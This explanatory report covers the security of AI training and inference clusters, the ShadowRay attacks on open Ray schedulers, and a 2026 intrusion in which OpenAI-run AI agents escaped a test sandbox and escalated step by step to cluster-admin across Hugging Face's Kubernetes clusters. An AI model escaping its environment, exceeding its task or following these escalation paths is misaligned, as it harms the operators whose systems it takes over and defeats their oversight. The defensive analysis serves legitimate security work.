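# Security of AI compute clusters and their control planes against targeted attacks

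## What an AI compute cluster is and what controls it

An AI compute cluster is a group of servers with accelerator chips, joined by a fast network, that an operator manages as one system to train AI models or serve them to users. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), though some companies, including Google, design their own. The cluster's software is divided into a data plane, which runs jobs, moves data and answers requests, and a control plane, which determines what runs where, who may do what, and how each machine is set up. An intruder who takes over the control plane can reach nearly everything it manages, rather than just the one server they would control after taking over a server in the data plane.

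### From the chip to the front door

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster-management software maker Lablup, describes a moderate-sized cluster of 63 servers, or nodes, on which the company Upstage trained a language model with 102 billion parameters. Each node has eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, for a total of 504. Each GPU has 192 gigabytes of fast memory, which holds the model's parameters (its weights) during training. A short-range link, NVLink, connects the eight GPUs inside a node, and eight InfiniBand ports of 400 gigabits per second each connect the node to the others. A separate network connects the nodes to about two petabytes of shared storage, which holds the training data and the checkpoints, saved copies of the model's state from which interrupted training can resume. Management traffic has its own Ethernet network. The operators keep these networks physically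 separate so that traffic on one does not slow another. This separation adds less security than it appears to, because the nodes connect to all of the networks.

NVIDIA's reference design for a 576-node cluster, the DGX SuperPOD, relies less on separate wiring and more on configuration to keep its networks apart. According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, users and cluster services work through one Ethernet network and administrators manage hardware through another, but both are virtual networks on the same physical network. Anyone with the right to reconfigure the switches can undo this separation.

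An inference cluster, which serves a finished model, contains much the same hardware but does a different kind of work. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into two phases. The GPUs first process the user's whole prompt at once, then produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading the full set of weights from memory again for each token. A gateway in front of the GPUs takes in requests, filters them, limits each user's consumption and routes requests to suitable servers, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

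The requests come from many tenants, the customers or teams that share one infrastructure. Operators may split a single accelerator among tenants, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that memory left uncleared after one tenant's task can expose that tenant's data to the next. An inference cluster has to accept input from strangers all day while the finished weights are loaded on its servers, whereas a training cluster can stay closed to all but a small staff.

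### The path of one training job

In NVIDIA's design, an engineer who wants to train a model on 60 nodes first connects to a jumphost, a gateway machine that is part of her company's ordinary office IT. From there she connects to a login node, where users prepare and submit jobs. The first point of entry to the cluster is therefore outside it, and is only as secure as the office network.

**Identity.** An identity service establishes who a user is, and a set of rules determines what that user may do. Anyone who controls the service can issue credentials in any user's name, including an administrator's, and so gain access to every machine that accepts them, often in more than one cluster. Slurm, a job scheduler widely used on research and AI clusters, has a simpler arrangement. *Authentication Plugins*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, tells administrators to put a shared cryptographic key on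 every host, which the hosts use to create and check credentials. An intruder with full rights on one node can therefore read the key and pose as any user to the other nodes. Since version 24.05, administrators can replace the key without restarting the whole cluster at once, which shortens the time a stolen key works, but the hosts still share a key.

**Scheduling.** The engineer's request now joins a queue. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, the scheduler Slurm allocates nodes to users, starts and monitors their jobs, and manages the queue of pending jobs. It uses a background program on every compute node. An older Slurm administrators' guide compares this program to a remote shell and explains that it has to run as root, the account with unlimited rights on a machine, because it launches jobs for all users. Anyone who controls the scheduler can therefore run anything on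 every compute node.

Kubernetes, the open-source system that places and runs containers across a cluster, concentrates power in the same way. Anyone with full permissions on its programming interface has "the equivalent of root access on every machine", according to O'Reilly's *Securing the Cluster*. Write access to etcd, the database in which Kubernetes keeps its state, is equivalent to root on the entire cluster, and read access lets an intruder gain further privileges fairly quickly, according to Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster*. Smaller permissions can also allow more than their names suggest. Kubernetes' unit of work is the pod, one or more containers that run together on a node. A user without permission to create pods can still create them if allowed to create a "deployment", which creates pods itself.

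Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, often runs on top of one of these systems. According to Ray's documentation, anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard or job service can run arbitrary code on the Ray cluster, and the operator has to supply the access controls. This access extends to every machine in the Ray cluster, which may not include every machine in the building.

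**Container runtime.** On each of the 60 nodes, a local agent passes the job to the container runtime. The runtime unpacks an image (the program with its libraries) and starts it in a container, which the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. An attacker who controls the runtime or breaks out of a container controls only that node and the jobs on it. But on cloud platforms, a pod can by default query a metadata service that may return the node's credentials, and the Kubernetes documentation warns that an attacker can use these to escalate within the cluster or into other services under the same account. The kubelet, which is the local agent in Kubernetes, is also a weak point because it accepts unauthenticated requests by default.

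**Network control.** While the job runs, its nodes constantly exchange data over the InfiniBand network, which a fabric manager configures. In NVIDIA's design, one product manages both the compute and the storage fabric. Anyone who controls the fabric manager can cut off nodes, reroute traffic or remove the partitions between groups of nodes, across everything the fabric connects. Many servers also carry a DPU (data processing unit), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Cloud operators often use DPUs to enforce the isolation between tenants so that the server's own operating system cannot alter it. Each DPU controls the traffic of one server, so whoever controls the software that configures all the DPUs controls traffic across the fleet.

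**Monitoring.** In Lablup's cluster, four monitoring programs on every node report about 751 metrics every 30 seconds, and five companies use the data. Someone with access to such data can learn which jobs run where and when they fail, and someone who can also edit the alerts can hide an intrusion. Most monitoring doesn't need permission to change anything, but some Kubernetes security add-ons request permission to read every secret in the cluster. This effectively gives them cluster-admin, the privilege that permits every action.

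**Installation and hardware management.** A head node installs the operating system on each node before any job runs. In NVIDIA's design, the head nodes store the system images for the compute, control and management machines, and also handle scheduling and metrics. An intruder on a head node can alter the images that every machine loads when it is next reinstalled, so wiping and reinstalling a suspect node would bring the intruder back.

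The management network and each server's baseboard management controller (BMC) sit below all of this. The BMC is a small computer that works even when the server's operating system is off. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a single BMC login lets someone use the server's keyboard and screen, choose its boot media, control its power and update its firmware. NVIDIA's security researchers describe a compromised BMC as a foothold that defenders may find difficult or impossible to detect. Each BMC controls only one server, but in the SuperPOD design the management network connects the BMCs of all the servers and of their DPUs, as well as the switches, the storage and the power units in the racks. An intruder on that network still needs a password or a flaw for each type of device, but if a whole fleet has the same BMC model and password, whatever works on one BMC will work on all of them.

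Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first machine to others, and the blast radius is everything that one compromise or fault can reach. Operators usually limit both through segmentation, which divides the system into zones with few, controlled connections between them. Segmentation is harder in AI clusters than in most systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that most of a training cluster's traffic runs between its own machines, in volumes that make traditional segmentation and inspection less useful. It describes the BMCs, the orchestration software and the fabric management as a "blast radius multiplier".

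### Why training is tightly coupled

The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished tight from loose coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The book grew out of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and covers nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other hazardous systems. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the others. Steps must happen without delay and in a fixed order, with little slack in equipment or staff. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay and improvisation, as a university does when it postpones a lecture. Perrow treated complexity separately. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex. Perrow called serious accidents in systems that are both "normal" because he thought they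 follow from the structure and that adding safety devices will not eliminate them.

Synchronous training, the usual method for large models, is tightly coupled by design. In each step every GPU works through its share of the data and computes a gradient, the correction that this share suggests for the weights. The GPUs then combine their gradients in a joint operation (all-reduce), and none can begin the next step until the operation is complete. For *N* workers with computing times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the step takes roughly

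*T* = max(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) + time for communication.

The formula does not include the chips' average speed. If each worker independently had probability *p* of being slow in a given step, the whole step would be slow with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a slow step has a probability of about 40% with 504 GPUs and is nearly certain with the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used at the peak of its Llama 3 training.

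In real clusters, workers do wait for the slowest one, but their delays are not independent. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs, to simulate how long every job would have lasted if no worker had lagged. Slow workers had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. Larger jobs were not affected more than smaller ones, and the causes were mostly uneven division of the work and pauses in the software, rarely faulty servers. The same workers tend to lag repeatedly. In one test in *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025), a single GPU was the slowest of its group in 98% of iterations. Whatever the cause, a slow GPU delays the group that computes a layer with it, that group delays the next stage of the model, and the late stage delays every other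 copy of the model when the copies combine their gradients.

Perrow noted that tightly coupled systems need buffers designed in advance, because there is no time to improvise them. Lablup's cluster is buffered by three spare nodes and by checkpoints taken roughly every two and a quarter hours during the main phase of training. When training is interrupted, the cluster loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. The spare nodes matter because the scheduler allocates either all 60 nodes or none.

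The cluster's complexity also made a fault hard to diagnose. When Upstage first started training at full scale, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of minutes. Tests on two to four nodes had shown no problem, and each node's read rate looked normal. The five companies had to compare their measurements to find that 60 nodes together were overloading the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. After repairs, the same step took less than eight minutes. No attacker was involved, but a defender who could see only one layer would have had as much trouble recognising an attack.

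Inference depends less on any single server than training does, because a gateway can send a request to another copy of the model when one server fails. But if all the copies take their configuration from the same control plane, one wrong or hostile change there can reach them all at once.

### What attackers want, and who they are

An attacker may want to steal from a cluster, hijack its computing power, disrupt it, or silently corrupt a model, and each goal requires a different kind of access.

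Model weights are a thief's main target, and stealing them requires read access and a route out of the cluster. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars and lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as ways to remove them. It also treats the size of the files, which runs to terabytes, as an advantage for the defender. That advantage shrinks as the connection gets faster. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, but 80 seconds over a single 100-gigabit link running at full speed. NVIDIA recommends at least two such links between a SuperPOD and its owner's network.

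Hijackers want to run their own jobs, such as cryptocurrency mining, at the owner's expense. They need only access to the scheduler, and they benefit from keeping the cluster working and its operators unaware of them.

Disruption requires the least access. When the nodes in a training job are tightly coupled, an attacker who controls one can stall all of them. An attacker may need no access to disrupt an inference service. Guo and Tomlinson note that requests requiring unusually heavy computation can slow or stop it.

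In silent corruption, the attacker changes the training data, weights or calculations so that the model turns out worse or has hidden behaviour, while the job appears to run normally. The attacker needs write access and the patience to stay unnoticed. Defective chips can corrupt calculations in a similar way by accident, as they sometimes return wrong results without any error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to such faults in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Nobody found sabotage in these cases, but small errors introduced by a saboteur might be mistaken for hardware faults.

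States are the most capable plausible attackers. IAPS names China and Russia, points to Chinese groups that stayed inside critical American networks for months or years, and judges that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand such attackers. Two analysts made this assessment after consulting 21 experts, and it is not based on tests of actual facilities. Criminal groups are less patient and often get in through shared software; Guo and Tomlinson cite NullBulge, which in 2024 poisoned code repositories that AI developers used. Other tenants may attack from inside the same machines, and employees or contractors may abuse their legitimate access.

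Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders. An agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks using tools. It may run inside the cluster with valid credentials and permission to execute code. Operators commonly confine that code to a sandbox, which may be an ordinary container. An agent that exceeds its task, or that an outsider has manipulated through its input, therefore already has access that an external intruder would first have to gain. The sandbox and the limits of any credentials the agent can reach separate it from the other nodes.

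## ShadowRay: attacks on clusters whose job scheduler asks for no password

Until November 2025, the job service of the Python framework Ray did not check who was submitting jobs. From at least September 2023, intruders took over clusters whose owners had left that service open to the internet. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running applications, disclosed the first campaign in March 2024, naming it ShadowRay, and a second, by different intruders, in November 2025.

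### How one request reaches every node

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which carry out most of it. A developer marks a Python function that can run remotely, and Ray sends it to a node with free processors or GPUs. AI teams use Ray to train, tune and serve models that are too large for one machine. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users.

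Ray's web dashboard displays the cluster's nodes and jobs and accepts new jobs. A job is a command for the cluster to run, and it can start any program, not only a Python one. Its code can get a list of the nodes from Ray and place further tasks on any of them. Ray has to offer these functions because ordinary training programs need them. One accepted request is therefore enough to run code on the whole cluster. Ray doesn't isolate the jobs on a cluster from each other or give developers different rights, so an intruder's job has the same rights as the owner's. According to Ray's documentation, whoever runs the platform is responsible for that separation.

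Whether an outsider can send that request depends on the network settings. A service can be set to accept connections from its own machine only, or from any network the machine is connected to. Oligo found the second setting in many public templates for deploying Ray and in Ray's official Kubernetes guide. On a machine with a public address and no firewall, that setting exposes the job service to the internet.

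### The first campaign, 2023 to 2024

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale, Ray's developer, fixed four. The fifth, that the job service requires no password, was listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and a note that Anyscale disputed it.

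Oligo later found that intruders had started using the open service before those reports. The oldest trace, from 5 September 2023, was a reverse shell, a connection that a compromised machine opens to the intruder, giving them a command line on it. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, gives the same starting month, but it cites Oligo, so it is not independent confirmation.

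Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Both figures can be right because each cluster has many nodes, but Oligo's summary also uses "thousands" for companies and servers that were merely exposed, meaning that an outsider could have reached them. The number of clusters is the better guide to actual intrusions, because most of the clusters Oligo identified already had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. Oligo also estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars, which is not a measure of what the intruders earned. It cited rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine.

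The attackers mainly used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency. One of their accounts ranked 148th of the 3,216 in its mining pool. The machines also held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some of the keys gave access to every machine in the cluster. In one case, the component that manages Ray under Kubernetes had administrator rights over Kubernetes, so whoever took over Ray could also take over everything else Kubernetes ran.

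The evidence of theft covers only part of this list. Job histories, which anyone could read on the open dashboards, showed that the intruders had repeatedly read files of password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack). For most of the tokens, Oligo established only that they were on machines the intruders controlled. An owner would still have to replace all of them, because copying a token doesn't change the original.

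### The second campaign, 2025

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that Oligo discovered the new campaign in early November 2025 and that it may have begun in September 2024. By the time of the report, the number of exposed Ray servers had apparently grown greatly. The report gives it as over 200,000 in one place and over 230,000 in another.

The count came from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and records which services answer at each address. It included honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only "a portion" of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised, without giving a number. The size of the increase is also uncertain. They compared the new figure with "a few thousand" servers at the time of the first campaign, but in the caption to their map they describe the increase as tenfold, which would put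 the starting point nearer 20,000. The figures support the claim that exposure became much more common, but they can't show how many clusters the intruders took over.

To find targets, the intruders sent a small test job to many addresses. Any server that ran it contacted an outside service, which showed the intruders that the server was open. They then sent a job that got the list of live nodes from Ray and submitted a separate task for each one, using a Ray setting that ties a task to a particular node. This let them move laterally without a second flaw or a stolen password. Firewalls between the nodes would have done little to stop them, because a worker node has to accept tasks from the scheduler to do any work.

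The compromised clusters then searched for other open Ray dashboards and sent them the same test. The campaign thus spread through the scheduler within a cluster and by scanning from one cluster to the next. A password on the job service would have prevented attackers from taking over new clusters through scanning, but it would not have contained an intruder who already had a job running.

To avoid notice, the intruders limited their jobs to about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave the miners the names of ordinary system processes. On one cluster with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the miner used 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use. The intruders also shut down rival groups' miners and blocked their connections, and they used some machines to attack websites.

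Compromised machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a repository on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November after Oligo reported it. The intruders had a new one on GitHub five days later, and replaced it within two hours when GitHub blocked it on 17 November. Removing the repositories interrupted the campaign but did not close any of the open job services it depended on. Lumelsky and Elbaz also inferred that a language model had written much of the code, which is plausible, but their only evidence is its comments and structure.

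One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. That is only a few thousand dollars per node, whereas renting a single A100 costs about $26,000 a year at the $3 an hour that Lumelsky and Elbaz cite. Most of the nodes were therefore probably ordinary servers without accelerators, so the case provides little evidence about the security of the largest training clusters. The loss could still have been serious for a smaller company. One server was connected to shared storage that held a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that the intruders copied the password to a production database, but only that they could have stolen the models.

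### Whether an open scheduler is a flaw

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale called the reports "bugs rather than vulnerabilities". Ray is designed to run code that its users send it, and its documentation told operators to keep it in a safe network and give it only trusted code. On this view, CVE-2023-48022 describes Ray working as intended but deployed where it should not have been. Anyscale accepted that Ray lacked authorization and planned to add it later, but said the change was complex and might break existing programs.

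Oligo replied that people exposed Ray anyway, often without knowing it. Industry experts it consulted had heard of neither the job interface nor the CVE. The CVE's disputed status made this worse, because many scanning tools ignore disputed entries, and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list this one at first. Oligo has a commercial interest, since it sells a tool that detects what such scanners miss, but the two campaigns support its main point. The Kubernetes guide does too, because maintainers can hardly rely on a warning against exposure if their own instructions encourage it.

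The trusted-network assumption can fail even for careful users who run Ray on a single machine and don't expose it to the internet. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), a post for Anyscale, describes a second flaw, which affected developers running Ray on their laptops. Ray tried to refuse requests from web browsers by checking how the sender identified itself, but in Firefox and Safari a malicious web page could change that identification. If the page also tricked the browser into treating the attacker's site and the laptop as the same place, it could send jobs to Ray. The developer only had to open the page. Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0, and in August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

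Version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, also introduced token authentication but left it off by default. The security company VulnCheck registered that default as a vulnerability with a severity of 9.3, in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. The registration was rejected. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model, and the registration conflicted with the entry from 2023. A vendor can thus keep a dangerous default out of the catalogue by declaring in advance that the product is safe only in certain environments. That may be a reasonable rule for a catalogue of defects, but an operator who uses the catalogue as a list of risks will miss some.

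### What the token changes

The maintainers have since moved closer to their critics' position. In August 2026 Saglam still described the token as optional, but said Anyscale was working to make it the default. According to the documentation for Ray's development version in November 2026, the token becomes the default in version 2.59 for single-machine clusters and in version 2.61 for all clusters. Under the new default, a head node without a token will not start.

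Every node and client holds the same secret token and sends it with each request, and Ray's *Token Authentication* extends the check beyond the dashboard to the other control-plane services. This check would have blocked the test jobs that attackers used to find targets in the second campaign. It does much less against an intruder who is already inside the cluster. Ray's clients attach the token to their requests automatically, as Anyscale explains, so a malicious job on one node could still place tasks on the others. Slurm's shared key has a similar weakness.

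Ray stores the token unencrypted by default and sends it over unencrypted HTTP, so anyone who can listen to the traffic can copy it. The token never expires, and an operator can replace it only by restarting the cluster. An operator can also turn off the token check with one setting.

Operators therefore still have to secure the network boundary. Saglam notes that every machine and service inside it is in effect authorized to submit work, and advises operators to keep it as tight as the work allows. Operators also have to encrypt the traffic and check saved system images and long-running notebooks for old versions of Ray. Teams that don't trust each other need separate clusters, because the token doesn't distinguish between users. Some platforms handle part of this work, such as Red Hat's OpenShift AI, which includes a controlled network for Ray as an enforced policy, so safety doesn't depend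 on each team reading the documentation.

### What a monitoring service gives away

Operators also leave monitoring services open to the internet. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA program that reads each GPU's model, identification number, temperature, load and errors, and publishes them for other software to collect. The security company Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found the program accessible without a password on more than 2,000 servers, as Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reported in October. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and had more than 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million.

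An outsider could read all of this without exploiting a flaw. About a quarter of the servers also had a vulnerability, CVE-2026-47483. They exposed a diagnostic function meant for programmers, and enough simultaneous requests to it could exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it. The operator would then be unable to monitor the GPUs, and jobs on the same server might slow down. Lava at first blamed careless operators, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official package. NVIDIA accepted it as a vulnerability, rated its severity 8.2, and now leaves the function off by default. Help Net Security mentions no attack that used it, so the servers are known only to have been exposed.

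Someone who reaches an open Ray scheduler can run programs, and from there read data, weights and passwords. DCGM Exporter reveals none of these, but it shows an attacker which servers are worth attacking and when they are busy. Lava also found more than 12,000 servers on which a second program, Node Exporter, revealed details of their high-speed network cards, including firmware versions that an attacker can check against lists of known flaws.

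The same data can interest governments. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, Lava used the data to identify 32 B300 GPUs, a model under strict US export controls, at internet addresses registered in China. Lava cautioned that such addresses do not prove where the hardware is.

It is often unclear who is responsible for the exposure. The largest group of open servers was at Voltage Park, a neocloud (a company that mainly rents out accelerator chips). Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had installed all the DCGM exporters and most of the Node Exporters. But customers cannot always fix the problem alone, because some providers run shared dashboards that reveal other customers.

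Monitoring tools can sometimes let attackers change a system as well as read data from it. AMD disclosed a flaw in its GPU metrics exporter, CVE-2026-0481, that could let an outsider change the GPUs' configuration without a password. The flaw affected only one installation method. AMD judged the practical risk much lower in modern data centres because they typically restrict network access. Ray's maintainers had made the same assumption about their users.

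## Hugging Face, July 2026: from one data-processing job to several clusters

In July 2026, intruders spread from a single data-processing job at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, to several of its Kubernetes clusters. They uploaded a dataset, as Hugging Face invites its users to do, and the company's software processed it. Unlike the ShadowRay attackers, they did not need an open job service. The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that they escaped from an isolated test environment while trying to solve a cybersecurity test.

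Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had carried out the intrusion. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs much of the intrusion to the minute and identifies the company's own configuration errors, which victims rarely publish. Several security companies have since examined its account step by step.

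Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. For the first two days the agents prepared the attack from a machine they had taken over elsewhere. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and 44% of all the recovered actions date from that day. Most of the actions led nowhere. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's analysis for the security-testing company SecureLayer7, counts only 56 that moved stolen data out.

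### From an uploaded dataset to a pod

A dataset on Hugging Face can include a configuration file that tells the loading software where to find the data. The loader ran in a pod on a production cluster and had two flaws, which the company explains in a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). First, a dataset could name files on the pod's own disk as its data, and the loader would return their contents. The agents used this flaw to obtain the loader's source code and its environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts), which included cloud keys and a database password. Second, the loader evaluated text in one configuration field as a template, which let the agents run their own code in the pod.

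Hugging Face limited the web addresses from which the loader could fetch data to an approved list. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), the list blocked every attempt by the agents to make the loader fetch credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service. The agents then turned to files on the pod's own disk, which the list did not cover.

The agents worked from a machine with no network path into the cluster. The pod wrote its results to datasets that the agents controlled, and the agents read them through Hugging Face's public API. A firewall between that machine and the cluster would not have helped, because the data-processing service carried commands in and results out.

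To prevent this, Hatagale advises operators to make the loader treat data fields as plain text and reject references to local files, and to keep long-lived passwords out of environment variables. The last measure helps even against undiscovered flaws. As Delinea points out, any flaw that lets an outsider read a program's files exposes at least the credentials the program holds, and the operator decides how many it holds.

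### From the pod to the node

At 10:10 on 11 July, the agents read the token that Kubernetes places in every pod by default and began to query the cluster's interface. Because they were now running code in the pod, they could also reach the metadata service directly, without depending on the loader's list of addresses. The service returned the node's credentials, which the agents used to log in to the cluster as the node. The cluster accepted the credentials because they were genuine.

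An operator can block pods from reaching the metadata service by changing a setting. Delinea considers this the most effective single fix in the chain, and Hugging Face has since applied it to all its workloads. *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had already described the same path from pod to node to cluster.

The agents next used the node's identity to get Kubernetes tokens belonging to a storage driver, the component that connects pods to their storage. The tokens were valid for 24 hours. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, so the agents could now do the same.

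A narrower role would have made the tokens much less useful. Operators often inherit broad roles from a component's maker, who can sometimes narrow them without losing functionality. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reports that the networking project Cilium removed a component's right to delete pods after finding that the component did not need it. A newer Kubernetes safeguard would probably have helped less. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes by default limits which services a node can request tokens for. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, this would very likely not have blocked the request, because it does not limit whose tokens the node can request.

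At 19:53 the agents created a privileged pod, which runs without most of the usual isolation, and gave it access to the node's entire disk. This gave them root access to the node. They then spread to eleven nodes using pods that recreated themselves, so deleting the pods alone would not have removed the agents.

An admission policy could have refused that pod. Kubernetes checks each request to create something against such a policy and rejects any that break the rules, even from a user who otherwise has the right to make them. Hugging Face had no policy against privileged pods. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a Kubernetes tutorial, explains that an automatic rule is better than asking people to review each pod because a reviewer will eventually miss one. But exempting the part of the cluster where storage and network components run leaves a gap for anyone who can create pods there. And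 Hatagale warns that an ordinary pod can be just as dangerous if its account can read the cluster's secrets.

Any one of these fixes alone might not have stopped the intrusion. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored post by a threat-intelligence team that recovered some of the agents' own files, reports that the agents had reached root on a node by three independent routes. Closing one route would have slowed the agents, which might have helped, but they would still have had the other two.

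### One secret with 136 keys

Six minutes after gaining root, the agents logged in to an internal database with the password they had copied from the pod's environment. Between 20:23 and 21:32 they read the cluster's secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. One held 136 keys, and Hugging Face traces the agents' activity during the rest of that day and the next to their reading of it.

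Encrypting the stored secrets would not have prevented it. According to trackr.live, Kubernetes decrypts a secret for anyone who has permission to read it, so encryption protects against disk theft but not against an authorized request. The damage depends on how many secrets one permission lets someone read. If Hugging Face had split the 136 keys among objects with separate permissions, the agents would have needed more than one successful read, though an intruder with full rights over the cluster could still have collected them all.

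It is safer not to store lasting keys there at all. One of the 136 keys let new machines join the company's private network, which runs on software from Tailscale. At 21:23 the agents used it to enrol a device of their own, and by the end they had enrolled 181. These devices could reach the internal networks on which Hugging Face builds and tests its software. Tailscale found no sign of a flaw in its product but says it should have been able to prevent the misuse anyway. It recommends replacing lasting keys with credentials that expire quickly, or sending requests through a proxy that adds the credential, so the program making the request never holds it. Tailscale sells such a proxy but admits that few of its customers have looked at it and that short-lived credentials take a lot of work to set up.

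The agents also found a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let them make valid tokens without contacting a server. Hugging Face saw them use these tokens only to read their own private datasets, and later replaced the key. An operator can keep such a key in special hardware or a cloud service that signs tokens but never reveals the key. This prevents theft of the key, but an intruder who takes over a program with access to the service can still use it to sign anything. Trackr.live therefore recommends putting a separate program in front of the service to check each token before requesting a signature.

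### One credential for several clusters

Up to this point the agents had taken over parts of one cluster. The secret with 136 keys also held the credential for an internal access broker, a service that connects the company's tools to its clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker the same credential for every cluster and placed that credential in a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. At 22:43 a single request to the broker returned the address and certificate of every cluster behind it. The agents had cluster-admin rights on two clusters within one second, then reached most of the others that accepted the same credential.

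The shared credential allowed an intrusion into one cluster to spread to several. A separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights the broker needed there, would have prevented this if Hugging Face had also stored the credentials separately. If they were all stored in one secret, an intruder who obtained it would have almost as much access as with a single broad credential. Delinea adds that a shared credential makes an investigation harder, because nobody can tell from the credential which cluster used it.

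The agents gained cluster-admin on several clusters about 13 hours after they first used the pod's token. Getting from the pod to root on a node took almost ten of those hours, and everything after that took less than three. By about 21:30 they had already read the first cluster's secrets, which in effect gave them control of that cluster. A defender therefore had much more time to act while the agents were still in a small part of the cluster than after they had reached the keys.

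### What the agents reached

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to contain challenges and solutions from cybersecurity tests. They also read records of search queries on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no changes to the internal database and no sign in the network logs of bulk copying from it. It also found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site.

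The agents obtained a token with write access to some of Hugging Face's internal code repositories and proposed a change meant to run code in the system that builds the company's software. According to trackr.live, a policy against harmful edits to build scripts blocked the change. Hugging Face later confirmed that its published container images and packages matched the expected versions. The cloud provider's permission checks refused every real change the agents attempted. The agents made their potentially destructive requests only as trial runs, which show whether an action would succeed without carrying it out.

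The losses were small compared with the access. The agents had cluster-admin on several clusters for more than a day and could have deleted everything running there. Some controls worked and protected the cloud account and the code, but inside the clusters Hugging Face avoided worse damage mostly because the agents were looking for something else.

SC Media's post also reports that the agents stored tools and stolen material in two public Hugging Face repositories, where anyone could have downloaded them. A count of customer files leaves out this exposure. The team recovered 510 files, including a cloud credential that was still valid when the agents posted it, several access tokens, a database credential with no expiry date, and 55 objects containing settings from the production cluster.

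### Detection and recovery

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts and credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. But the system did not raise the alert's priority or page the staff on call. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* instead attributes the problem to a failure to connect the signals. Delinea, Hatagale and trackr.live describe signals that the system connected correctly but failed to escalate, which fits the company's first account better. The failure happened on a weekend, and almost 40 hours passed between the agents' first cluster-admin access on Saturday night and their last recovered action on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

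The investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 events. They first gave the logs to commercial language models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own servers. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

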